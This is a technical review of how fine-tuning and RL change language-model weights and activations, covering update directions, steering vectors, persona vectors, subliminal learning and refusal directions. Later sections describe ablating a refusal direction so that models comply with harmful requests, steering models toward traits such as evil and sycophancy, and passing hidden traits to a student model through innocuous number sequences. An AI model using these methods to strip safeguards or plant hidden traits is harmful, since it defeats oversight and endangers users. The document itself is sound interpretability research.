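A low count of changed weights may only mean that most of the changes are small, because rounding can hide small changes. In finer number formats, the share of weights that appear changed rises from under 1% to over 99%. Significance thresholds similarly hide genetic loci with small effects, which is why larger studies of height found more loci.

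Changes just above the threshold also look too large. If the master copy of a weight moves by 0.6 of the gap between bf16 values, the stored weight moves by the whole gap, which overstates the change by two-thirds. This is similar to the Beavis effect, although rounding also understates some changes, such as a move of 1.4 gaps, which is rounded to one.

Rounding differs from a significance threshold in two important ways. First, a locus that a study misses still affects people's height, whereas a weight change that rounding removes has no effect on the bf16 model that people use. Second, the threshold selects loci by their effect on the trait, while rounding selects weights by how far they moved relative to their size, which is a poor guide to their influence on behaviour.

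Most published RL models do differ from their starting points in only a minority of their weights, and in far fewer than SFT models do. But this count mainly measures how small the accumulated changes are, so it is poor evidence that RL works through a few important weights.

### Is the changed subnetwork special?

Mukherjee and colleagues had two further reasons to think that RL picks out particular weights. One was that different runs changed many of the same weights. When they repeated a DPO run with a different random seed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. The overlap was still well above chance when they also changed the data and the training method.

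The chance figure assumes that every weight is equally likely to change, which isn't true in bf16. Suppose half the weights are small enough to change in 66% of runs, and the other half are larger and change in 7%. About 37% of the weights then change in each run, and two runs overlap by about 60% even if they have nothing else in common. Differences in weight size could therefore produce an overlap like the one observed, although runs from the same model presumably also share some gradients. A better baseline would compare weights of similar size.

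The other reason was a retraining experiment. The researchers recorded which weights had changed by the end of a run, returned to the starting model, and trained again on the same data with all the other weights frozen. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps in the reasoning. The retrained models did slightly better than the models from the first runs. The DPO model averaged 41.9% on five tests, up from 40.3%, and the PRIME model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, up from 69.8%.

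The retrained models also ended up with nearly the same weights as the originals. For DPO, 94.0% of the weights matched, but this includes the weights outside the subnetwork, which had to match because they stayed at their starting values in both runs. If those made up about 80% of the model, as in similar DPO models, then about 70% of the weights that were free to differ matched. All of the weights matched at a tolerance of 0.0001, but a weight of 0.01 can move to the next bf16 value and still count as a match at that tolerance.

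Training the subnetwork alone was sufficient in this experiment, so the frozen weights didn't need to change. Without a random set of weights as a control, the experiment can't show that the subnetwork was necessary, or better than any other set of the same size. The researchers also needed a complete training run to find the subnetwork.

Zhu and colleagues did include a random control, in experiments on a model with 1.5 billion weights. After 320 steps, the average score on four mathematics tests was 57.4% when they trained all the weights, 56.2% when they trained only the 74% of weights that their theory recommended, and 55.3% when they trained a random 74%. Training only the principal half of the weights gave 53.8%, and training only the other half gave 55.4%. The choice of weights may matter, but only by one or two percentage points.

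Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained only a random 1% of the weights at a time. They tried 20 random sets on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and nearly all of them matched or beat full RL training on mathematics and a sorting task. Any two sets shared only about 1% of their weights. Performance held up fairly well down to 0.05% of the weights and collapsed at around 0.01%. However, restricted training was less stable, and the 1% sets needed a learning rate 100 times higher than usual.

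These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who used the Fisher information to select weights before training. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, training the most sensitive 0.1% recovered 85% of the improvement from full RL training, and training the top 5% recovered 99%. Random sets of the same size did substantially worse.

The learning rate might explain the difference. With Adam, each weight moves by about the same amount per step, so training a random 1% of the weights produces about 1% of the usual improvement per step. Making the steps 100 times larger restores the usual improvement, at least as long as the effects of the changes add up. Adewuyi and colleagues used exactly this increase. Sensitive weights tend to have larger gradients, so they need a smaller increase. Random sets might have caught up with them at a higher learning rate.

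If this is right, changing some weights is more efficient than changing others, but RL doesn't depend on any particular set. Many small sets would each be sufficient, as in the earlier example of refusal with 1,000 interchangeable parts. If an auditor found one such set and froze it, further training might still produce the same behaviour through other weights.

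## Does a weight update work through a few of its directions?

RL can produce much the same behaviour by changing many different sets of weights, so it may be better to count causes by direction than by weight. An update that changes millions of weights may affect behaviour through only a few of its directions.

### Counting directions and weighing them

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by strength:

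$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

Piece $i$ multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs that multiple of $u_i$. The $v_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, as are the $u_i$. The squared singular values therefore add up to the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$, which researchers call the energy of the update.

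Let $p_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j \sigma_j^2$ be the share of the energy in direction $i$. Hill's effective numbers then become measures of rank. With $q = 0$, the formula counts every direction with nonzero strength. With $q = 2$, it gives the participation ratio, the effective number of directions by energy. As $q$ grows, it approaches the stable rank, $1/p_1$, which depends only on the strongest direction's share.

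Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1. Its energy is $100 + 999 = 1{,}099$, and the strongest direction accounts for 9.1% of it. Counting the nonzero singular values gives 1,000 directions, while the participation ratio gives 110 and stable rank gives 11.

These numbers mean little without a baseline. For a matrix of random noise with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the stable rank is close to

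$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2},$$

which is 250 for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. A stable rank of 11 would therefore be highly concentrated, although a simple count gives 1,000 for both matrices.

In October 2026, Altaf made this comparison for five measures. He trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers and used the difference between two random initialisations of the model as the noise. The table gives each measure as a share of the maximum possible rank.

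| Measure | SFT update | Noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the energy | 0.541 | 0.716 | 25% |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 50% |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% |

(The entropy effective rank is the $q = 1$ formula applied to shares of $\sigma_i$ instead of $\sigma_i^2$.)

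The update is almost indistinguishable from noise by the simple count, and Altaf at first thought it was diffuse. But its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both results hold because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise, but most of the energy is in the tail.

### Scrambled text gives the most concentrated update

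To test whether a concentrated update is a sign that the model learned something simple, such as a style of answering, Altaf trained on other kinds of text with the same optimiser settings and about the same number of tokens. The table gives stable rank, again as a share of the maximum, and includes his DPO runs on genuine and half-swapped preferences.

| Matrix | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
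| Random noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| Update from instructions (SFT) | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Update from Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Update from Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Update from Wikipedia with the words shuffled | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Update from DPO | 0.053 | not run |
| Update from DPO with half the labels swapped | 0.055 | not run |

Instruction training gave updates about as concentrated as those from Wikipedia or code. The most concentrated update in both models came from text with its words in random order, although a model can learn little from such text beyond word frequencies. Altaf doesn't know why this happened. In SmolLM2, 21% of that update's energy was in a single direction.

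The content of the training data had more influence on which directions the update used. Altaf measured how much the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix overlapped between runs, where 1 means identical and about 0.03 is expected by chance. In Qwen, the overlap was 0.26 to 0.32 for two runs on the same kind of data and 0.20 to 0.22 for runs on different data. This measure didn't distinguish real preferences from half-swapped ones, because it ignores the sign of a direction. The cosine between whole updates, which keeps the sign, was 0.084 between two DPO runs on real preferences, but 0.040 and 0.001 between those runs and the half-swapped one.

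The same general pattern appears in released models. Altaf measured thirteen pairs of models with up to 8 billion weights, including chat models, specialists in code and mathematics, and successive training stages of OLMo 2. Every update had 91% to 99% of full rank when measured by counting, but its stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times below that of noise. The OLMo RL update is too small to interpret, because only 3% of its directions are stronger than bf16 rounding alone could produce. Altaf also compared an OLMo model with a checkpoint that looked like its base but turned out to be unrelated. The difference had a stable rank 4.4 times below that of noise, about the same as a real update.

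The effective rank of the full weight matrices also doesn't show how deep a change goes, because it can stay almost the same when an update badly damages the model. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that post-training is superficial because it barely changes this rank. Altaf confirmed the measurement for Qwen3-0.6B, where post-training changed the rank by 0.13%. But his random update of the same size changed it by only 0.5%, and that update ruined the base model's ability to do mathematics.

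### One enlarged direction is enough for RL reasoning

Researchers have to test the strong directions separately to find out whether they affect behaviour. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took models trained with RL, kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's update, and added it to the base model. On reasoning tests, the rebuilt models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. One direction was not enough for models trained with SFT or distillation (training on another model's answers).

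The 99% figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it overstates the share of the *improvement* that the direction recovers. A model with no improvement could still have a high ratio. For example, one of the paper's Qwen3-8B models scored 94.35% on GSM8K after full training and 84.30% after a tenth of it, so the early version already had a ratio of 89%. The main conclusion probably still holds after this correction. Over six tests, the same model gained 12.8 points after the first tenth of training, and losing 1% of its final accuracy would lower its score by only about half a point.

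A more serious qualification is that Cai and colleagues enlarged the direction until it was as large as the whole update. This multiplies a direction with a share $p_1$ of the energy by $1/\sqrt{p_1}$, so one with 4% of the energy becomes five times stronger than in the trained model. If effects were proportional to strength and the enlarged direction reproduced the full improvement, the direction at its original strength would contribute only a fifth of that improvement. Its true contribution could be higher, because performance levelled off as they strengthened the direction, peaking at about 0.7 times the full size. The experiment shows that the direction is sufficient when enlarged, but not how much it contributes in the trained model.

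Also, "one direction" here means one per matrix. Qwen3-8B has 252 attention and feedforward matrices, so its rebuilt version has 252 changed directions.

The enlargement may also explain part of the contrast with SFT. The SFT and distillation updates were 10 to 100 times larger than the RL updates. Putting such a large change into a single direction might damage the model even if the same direction would have improved it at a lower strength. Trying several strengths on the SFT models would test this explanation.

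Cai and colleagues also tested other directions one at a time. The strongest direction improved reasoning the most, but several others also improved it substantially. This suggests some redundancy, so removing the strongest direction from a trained model might not remove the improvement.

The strongest direction also changed steadily during training. In one test, Cai and colleagues predicted its final state from the first 40% of an RL run. The resulting model averaged 53.3%, compared with 46.3% for the actual model at the 40% mark and 53.4% after full training. For two other RL algorithms, the prediction recovered only about two-thirds of the remaining improvement in one case and half in the other.

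### What happens to safety and knowledge

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on five released models and tested abilities other than mathematics. Keeping only the enlarged direction lowered 16 of 20 scores for safety, knowledge and instruction-following. In a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, safety fell from 86.6% to 82.2% and instruction-following from 53.4% to 46.7%. They conclude that the weaker directions preserve these abilities.

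For one model, Ye and colleagues also list scores for what appears to be its starting point, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Test | Before RL | After RL | Strongest direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (SafetyBench) | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| Instruction-following (IF-Eval) | 78.7% | 78.2% | 74.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.6% | 74.3% | 71.2% |
| Harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 45.0% | 52.9% | 49.6% |

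RL barely changed the first three scores, but the enlarged direction alone lowered them below the starting model's. Removing weaker directions that only added safety or knowledge would not do that, so the enlarged direction itself must do some damage. The weaker directions might cancel this damage in the full update, which would be a case of epistasis, or the direction might be harmful only when enlarged. Testing it at its original strength would show which. On MMLU-Pro, where RL did help, the enlarged direction recovered 58% of the gain.

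The main exception was a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Its safety score rose from 45.2% to 66.1% and its MMLU score from 61.5% to 67.8%, while instruction-following fell by three points. Unlike the others, this model had gone through SFT both before and after RL. Ye and colleagues suggest that keeping one direction undid some of the damage from SFT, but they don't know whether the model kept its reasoning ability.

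They also trained models with RL and, every ten steps, kept only the strongest direction of the weight update. The models earned much lower rewards on the training questions but did only slightly worse on new ones. The weaker directions may therefore help a model fit its training questions without improving its reasoning much.

### Thirteen trainable numbers

Researchers can also test how much of an update is needed by restricting it before training. In 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reported that rank-1 adapters matched full training in RL on mathematics. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters. In SFT, low-rank adapters fell behind full training once the training data exceeded their capacity.

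Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. The update to each matrix is

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top},$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the two strongest directions of the original weights, the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Different matrices can share the same $v_i$. With 13 trainable numbers, RL raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%, and with 120 it reached 95%. SFT reached only 83% and 84%.

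Some of this improvement may be in the format of the answers, because the same untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K in their experiments with harder mathematics, which used a different test set-up. Those experiments are a better test because they include competition problems. The table gives the share of full RL training's improvement that the small adapters achieved, averaged over six tests.

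| Model | Gain from full training | About 15 numbers | About 200 numbers | About 100,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.3 points | 29% | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.9 points | 66% | 87% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 22.3 points | not reported | 29% | 80% |

The mathematics model had the most room to improve and needed the most trainable numbers. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. Morris and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, suggest that the models already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change their style, for example by writing longer solutions.

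Training only thirteen numbers doesn't mean the behaviour change has only thirteen causes, because those numbers alter billions of weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, the adapter changes up to two directions in each of 196 matrices. The $P_i$ are also random, so many other sets of thirteen numbers would presumably work about as well. RL with TinyLoRA succeeds by working entirely through each matrix's strongest directions, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary RL tends to avoid the weights most closely tied to those directions.

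Restricting the rank might also help by stabilizing training. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that RL could collapse when an adapter's rank exceeded a threshold. However, Qwen3-8B did better with a method that allowed high-rank updates of a restricted form. The success of rank-1 adapters therefore doesn't show that an unrestricted update would use one direction.

### Why RL might need so few directions

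The usual explanation is that RL gives the model little information. Thinking Machines estimate that an answer marked right or wrong provides about one bit, however long it is. Their RL run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 bits, far less than 3 million trainable numbers can store. In SFT, every token of the example answer carries information, and nothing marks which tokens matter. In RL, features unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out over many answers. This explains why a small adapter can be enough, but not why an unrestricted update would concentrate in one direction.

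Ye and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradients. For a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix is $\delta x^{\top}$, where $x$ is the input to the matrix and $\delta$ describes how the token's probability depends on the matrix's output. Each token's gradient is rank-one, and the total gradient is a weighted sum of them.

A sum of rank-one matrices can have any rank, though, and SFT gradients have the same form. For one direction to dominate, the terms have to share a component. Suppose 10,000 tokens each contribute a gradient of length 1, every $\delta$ has a cosine of 0.1 with one fixed direction, and every $x$ has a cosine of 0.1 with another. The shared part of each gradient then has size $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, and these parts add up to 100. If the rest of each gradient is random, it also adds up to about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, but spread over thousands of directions.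 The shared direction therefore has about half the energy of the sum, although it has only a ten-thousandth of the energy of each token's gradient.

The shared part need not be useful. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) examined how RL on programming problems changed the matrix that turns activations into token scores. With every training method, one direction dominated the update at first. Updates gradually moved away from it under methods that balanced successes and failures, but not under methods that gave more weight to failures. That direction pushed the scores of over 99.9% of the vocabulary the same way, including those of Chinese, Russian and Thai tokens. Given 100 attempts at each problem, a model trained with one of the unbalanced methods solved 60.5% of the problems, compared with 66.0% for the best balanced method, probably because the first model's answers were less varied.

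RL updates also vary in how concentrated they are. Ye and colleagues found one strong direction and many weak ones that together held nearly all the energy, and the differences in Zheng and colleagues' code-trained models were even more spread out. At the other extreme, Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a model to play chess using rank-32 adapters and found an average effective rank of 2.5. In the matrix that changed most, one direction held 89% of the energy. Because the adapters allowed at most 32 directions, this result doesn't show how concentrated an unrestricted update would be.

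### Supervised updates need more directions

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, tested a less drastic cut on models trained with SFT. They removed every direction weaker than a threshold derived from the theory of random noise, and left the rest at their original strength. Across two models and seven tasks, the edited models kept 97.3% of the tuned models' accuracy on the task they were trained for. This figure is another ratio of accuracies, so it may overstate how much of the improvement survived.

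The edit also repaired 80.9% of the damage that SFT had done to other abilities. Training Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions had cut its GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the edit recovered most of the loss. Training the same model on a reasoning task instead lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from 96% to 81%, and the edit raised it to 94.5%.

This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, who found that safety usually fell when they removed the weaker directions. But Abro and Tahir didn't enlarge the directions they kept, which is another reason to suspect that enlargement caused some of the damage in the RL experiments.

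Much of the repair may come simply from making the update smaller. Mixing the base and tuned weights, without singling out any directions, repaired 76.3% of the damage and kept 97.5% of the task accuracy. The spectral edit preserved more of the unintended improvements, 73.1% compared with 55.8% for mixing. In Altaf's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.4 points, while weakening only the weaker directions made no clear difference. However, the same uniform shrinking seemed to lower accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions.

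The weak directions can also affect behaviour. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) found that removing them from SFT updates preserved accuracy and made models rely less on misleading cues in the training data. An auditor who looked only at the strongest directions could miss this reliance.

More directions seem to matter when training teaches a model a whole domain. *Diffract* (2026) examined continued pretraining, in which a model reads a large amount of specialised text. For a model with 1 billion weights, removing the weakest 30% of directions lowered GSM8K accuracy by about a tenth. A model with 7 billion weights tolerated the removal of 50%, and one with 13 billion tolerated 70%, but hundreds or thousands of directions still remain in a typical matrix.

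Almost all fine-tuning thus concentrates most of the update's size in a few directions, even when it teaches the model next to nothing. The evidence that a few directions per matrix are enough comes mostly from RL on mathematics, in models that could already solve many of the problems. Supervised training needs more directions, and how many depends on the task. The evidence on safety concerns side effects more than deliberate safety training. Even in RL, several directions can each produce much of the improvement, so an auditor who removes the strongest one still has to check whether the behaviour remains.

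## Can one vector added to the activations reproduce a fine-tuned behaviour?

A steering vector makes the same change to a layer's activations whatever the text, while the change from a direction in a weight update depends on the text. If one steering vector could make a base model behave like the tuned one, the effective number of effects, counted in activations, might be as low as 1, even if fine-tuning changed millions of weights.

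### Adding a vector and taking it away

The usual way to compute a steering vector needs two sets of texts, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream $h$ at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \overline{h}_{\text{with}} - \overline{h}_{\text{without}}.$$

A researcher can measure what fine-tuning changed by running the base and tuned models on the same texts and averaging the difference between their activations, which gives a vector $v$. The researcher can also train $v$ directly, starting it at zero and adjusting it with gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen. Either way, the model then runs with $h + \alpha v$ in place of the activation $h$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

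Adding $v$ to the base model tests sufficiency, and removing it from the tuned model tests necessity. If $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, the simplest removal replaces $h$ with $h - (h\cdot\hat v)\hat v$. This deletes everything along that direction, including whatever the base model already had there. A gentler version puts back the base model's component:

$$h_{\text{tuned}} + \big((h_{\text{base}} - h_{\text{tuned}})\cdot\hat v\big)\,\hat v,$$

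which undoes only what fine-tuning changed along $\hat v$.

### Vectors that improve mathematics

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and used RL on mathematics problems to train one vector added at the end of each layer. They compared this with full RL tuning across 16 combinations of model, training set and test set. The vectors matched or beat full tuning in six combinations, fell less than two points short in two, and four to seven points short in eight. On GSM8K, both methods raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 66.0% to 87.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 29.3% to 86.5% with full tuning and to 79.9% with the vectors, which is 88% of the improvement. In the eight combinations with the largest shortfalls, rank-4 adapters came within about three points of full tuning, so part of the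 remaining improvement probably requires a change that varies with the input.

These models had a vector at each of their roughly 30 layers. A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), trained a vector at one layer at a time. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The models chose each token at random according to its probability, except in the second row.

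| Set-up | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| No training, always the most probable token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| Vector at one layer | 40.1% (layer 16) | 24.7% (layer 9) |
| Vectors at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full RL tuning | 43.8% | 26.4% |

No single-layer vector matched the full set, though several came close. Always choosing the most probable token, with no training, gives about a third of the Qwen model's improvement and two-thirds of the Llama model's (second row). When the steered models also chose tokens this way, several single-layer vectors did match the full set. Sinii and colleagues suggest that a single vector targets the right mechanism but can't make the model's choices predictable enough.

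The gains from different layers are far from additive. In the Qwen model, the gains from the 28 single-layer vectors add up to about 21 times the gain from using vectors at every layer at once. Adding a vector works at nearly any layer, so success at layer 16 is poor evidence that fine-tuning acts there.

The vectors don't all work in the same way either. The one at the Qwen model's last layer mainly makes answers more likely to begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of that vector's gain. The shifts caused by vectors at earlier layers were similar to one another by the end of the network (cosine similarity of at least 0.75), but much less similar to the last layer's shift (about 0.21). A constant vector can therefore improve this model's mathematics in at least two ways, and we can't tell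 from a test score which of them, if either, full RL tuning uses.

### A constant shift in image and video models

RL can also teach an image model to write requested words legibly in a picture. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (November 2026) found that the internal change mostly doesn't need to differ between requests, even though the words do.

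A diffusion transformer turns random noise into an image over a series of steps. Meral and colleagues froze the base models and, without using the reward, fitted steering vectors so that each step's output matched that of an RL-tuned model. The vectors were the same for every prompt, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had 188 of them, with separate vectors for different blocks, for early and late steps, and for the passes with and without the prompt. Together, the vectors had 1.5% as many parameters as the RL-trained adapter.

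The fitted vectors recovered 90% to 96% of the reward gain of six RL-tuned image models, and 90% and 112% for two video models. Recovery can exceed 100% because the vectors are fitted to match the tuned model's output, and small errors can by chance raise the reward. Vectors that Meral and colleagues trained directly with RL slightly exceeded the gains of both image models tested.

The average difference in activations between the base and tuned models did much worse than the fitted vectors. It recovered only 12% to 79% of the gain in the image models. For writing words, it recovered 21.5%, compared with 94.4% for the fitted vectors. Nearly all of the fitted vectors' gain came from the part of them at right angles to the average. A researcher who relied on the average would have wrongly concluded that a constant shift explains little of this behaviour.

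Fixed vectors worked less well after supervised training. DreamBooth, a supervised method, teaches an image model a new subject from a few pictures. For six invented people, steering vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, while an adapter of the same size recovered 81% to 91%. The vectors captured a subject's general appearance but missed details such as the painted face of a toy cat. After RL, an adapter of the same size had no detectable advantage over the vectors. This fits the earlier finding that supervised updates need more directions, although learning a new face is a special case of supervised training.

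Meral and colleagues also tested whether the vectors and the RL update work through the same mechanism. In Stable Diffusion, the parts of the network that draw the image use information from the parts that process the prompt. The researchers replaced that information with the base model's version and left everything else unchanged. The steered model kept 20.5% of its gain in writing words, and the RL-tuned model kept 26.4%. These similar losses are better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar scores would be.

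Still, the paper's title is stronger than its claims. Meral and colleagues say they don't claim that the tuned model needs these vectors or that the RL update has low rank. Cutting two of the RL-trained adapters down to rank 1 kept only 43% and 63% of their gains. The fitted vectors' effect was also spread over the network. Keeping only the vectors in the first, middle or last third of the blocks gave gains in writing words of 0.167, 0.193 and 0.048, compared with 0.325 for all of them. The formula for the effective number of effects gives about 2.5 thirds out of 3.

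### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applied the averaging method to character traits such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make things up. An automated procedure takes a description of a trait and writes prompts that encourage or discourage it. The trait's vector is the average activation during responses that show the trait minus the average during responses that don't. Adding this vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct brought out the trait.

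They then fine-tuned the models on data meant to cause bad behaviour. This data included wrong answers to mathematics problems, which unexpectedly also made the models more evil and sycophantic. Across the tuned models, the shift along a trait's vector correlated strongly with how much the model showed that trait. The vectors came from prompting, not from the fine-tuned models, so this is a real prediction. But the correlation can't show that the shift caused the behaviour, since the shift could accompany other changes that matter more.

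Subtracting the vector after training reduced the unwanted traits but also made the models less capable. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards worked better. Suppose the data would push a model 5 units along the sycophancy vector. If the researcher adds those 5 units, the model already fits that aspect of the data, so there is little pressure to change the weights to produce them. The method limited the shift in personality with little or no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

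Both methods are useful, but neither shows that a tuned model produces the trait through this vector. Subtracting a vector can cancel a change that arose another way. Adding the vector during training removes the pressure to learn the trait by any route, so its success mainly shows that the vector is a good substitute for what training would have done. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly describes persona vectors as a summary of a model's representations, not a full account of the mechanism.

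Some traits don't yield a usable vector. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in two models. In Qwen3-8B, steering amplified 28 traits, 24 were already strong without it, and one resisted. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, steering amplified 18, 29 were already strong, and 5 resisted. They couldn't compute a vector for the remaining trait, evil, because the model refused to write any evil responses to average.

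They solved this by computing the vector in a version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding it to the original model's activations raised the evil score to as much as 62 out of 100, though the model sometimes detected harmful content in its own reasoning and went back to refusing. A failure to extract a vector from a model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the direction. The experiment had no control with random vectors of the same length, so some of the effect might come from disturbing the activations in any direction.

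Zeng and colleagues also added persona vectors to Qwen3-8B two at a time, at full strength. Of 171 pairs, 64 kept both traits, 67 kept one but weakened the other, and 40 weakened both by more than 20 points. This looks like epistasis, where one vector changes the effect of another, but two strong vectors together may simply push the model too far from its normal activations. A behaviour change that involves several traits may not be the sum of their separate vectors.

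### Learning a vector from lists of numbers

Some of the best evidence that a single vector can reproduce a fine-tuned behaviour in a language model comes from subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model an instruction saying that it loved cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out sequences with a possible link to cats and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose cats 68% of the time, up from 2% before training.

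The researchers computed the average shift in activations caused by the cat instruction (the teacher vector) and the average shift caused by fine-tuning (the student vector). The two vectors became closely aligned during training. In a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

They then added the student vector to the original model, which made it choose cats much more often. Replacing the student's component along that vector with the original model's (the gentler removal described above) eliminated more than half of the effect. Removing the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers almost completely prevented the preference from spreading.

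The vector also helps explain which traits spread. Steering could not bring out four of the 16 animals, and students didn't learn those four from the numbers either. The numbers also didn't pass traits to a different model, presumably because the vector's traces in them are specific to the model that generated them.

In a second set of experiments, the teacher had no instruction and was instead steered with a chosen vector while it wrote numbers. The student acquired that vector, even when it was random and had no recognisable meaning. This happened with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, though the effect was weaker and less consistent with full fine-tuning. When the teacher had the cat instruction instead, the student picked up the preference only with LoRA and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Full fine-tuning failed to transfer the preference in all three models tested.

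Blank and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The gradient from the teacher's numbers has a small but consistent component along the teacher vector. With plain gradient descent, a few adapter weights with very large gradients dominate the updates, while Adam rescales the updates so that the small component can accumulate. The training method can therefore affect whether a behaviour change takes the form of one vector, and LoRA results may overstate how often that happens in ordinary fine-tuning.

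Even in this case, one vector accounts for only part of the effect. The original model predicts the teacher's numbers better when given the cat instruction, and adding the teacher vector instead achieved only 32% of that improvement. In the Qwen model, the student vector did not fully reproduce or fully remove the preference for cats. Blank and colleagues also chose different layers and strengths for different tests, which made a single vector more likely to succeed than if they had fixed the layer and strength in advance.

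### Is refusal one direction?

The best-known claim of this kind comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which subtracted a chat model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting vector's direction from the activations at every layer and token made chat models comply with harmful requests they had nearly always refused. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless requests. The paper concluded that this one direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

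Later work found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and in all of them found sets of up to five perpendicular directions in which every positive mixture controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were similar to one another, but less similar to those for refusing requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Steering with any of these directions had much the same effect, but removing them showed that several components were involved.

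Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A prompt designed to get around a model's safety training can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

The 2024 result can be correct even if refusal has several components, because a difference of averages combines everything that differs between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a model has two separate signals and refuses if either is above 0.5. Harmless requests leave both at 0, and harmful ones raise both to 0.8, so the difference of averages is $(0.8, 0.8)$. Adding this vector to a harmless request causes refusal, and removing its direction from a harmful one sets both signals to 0 and prevents refusal. The vector passes both tests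 even though the model has two routes to refusal.

The refusal direction is also weak evidence of what fine-tuning changed. It is the difference between the same tuned model's activations on two kinds of request, and part of that difference may have existed before fine-tuning.

### Different vectors, same behaviour

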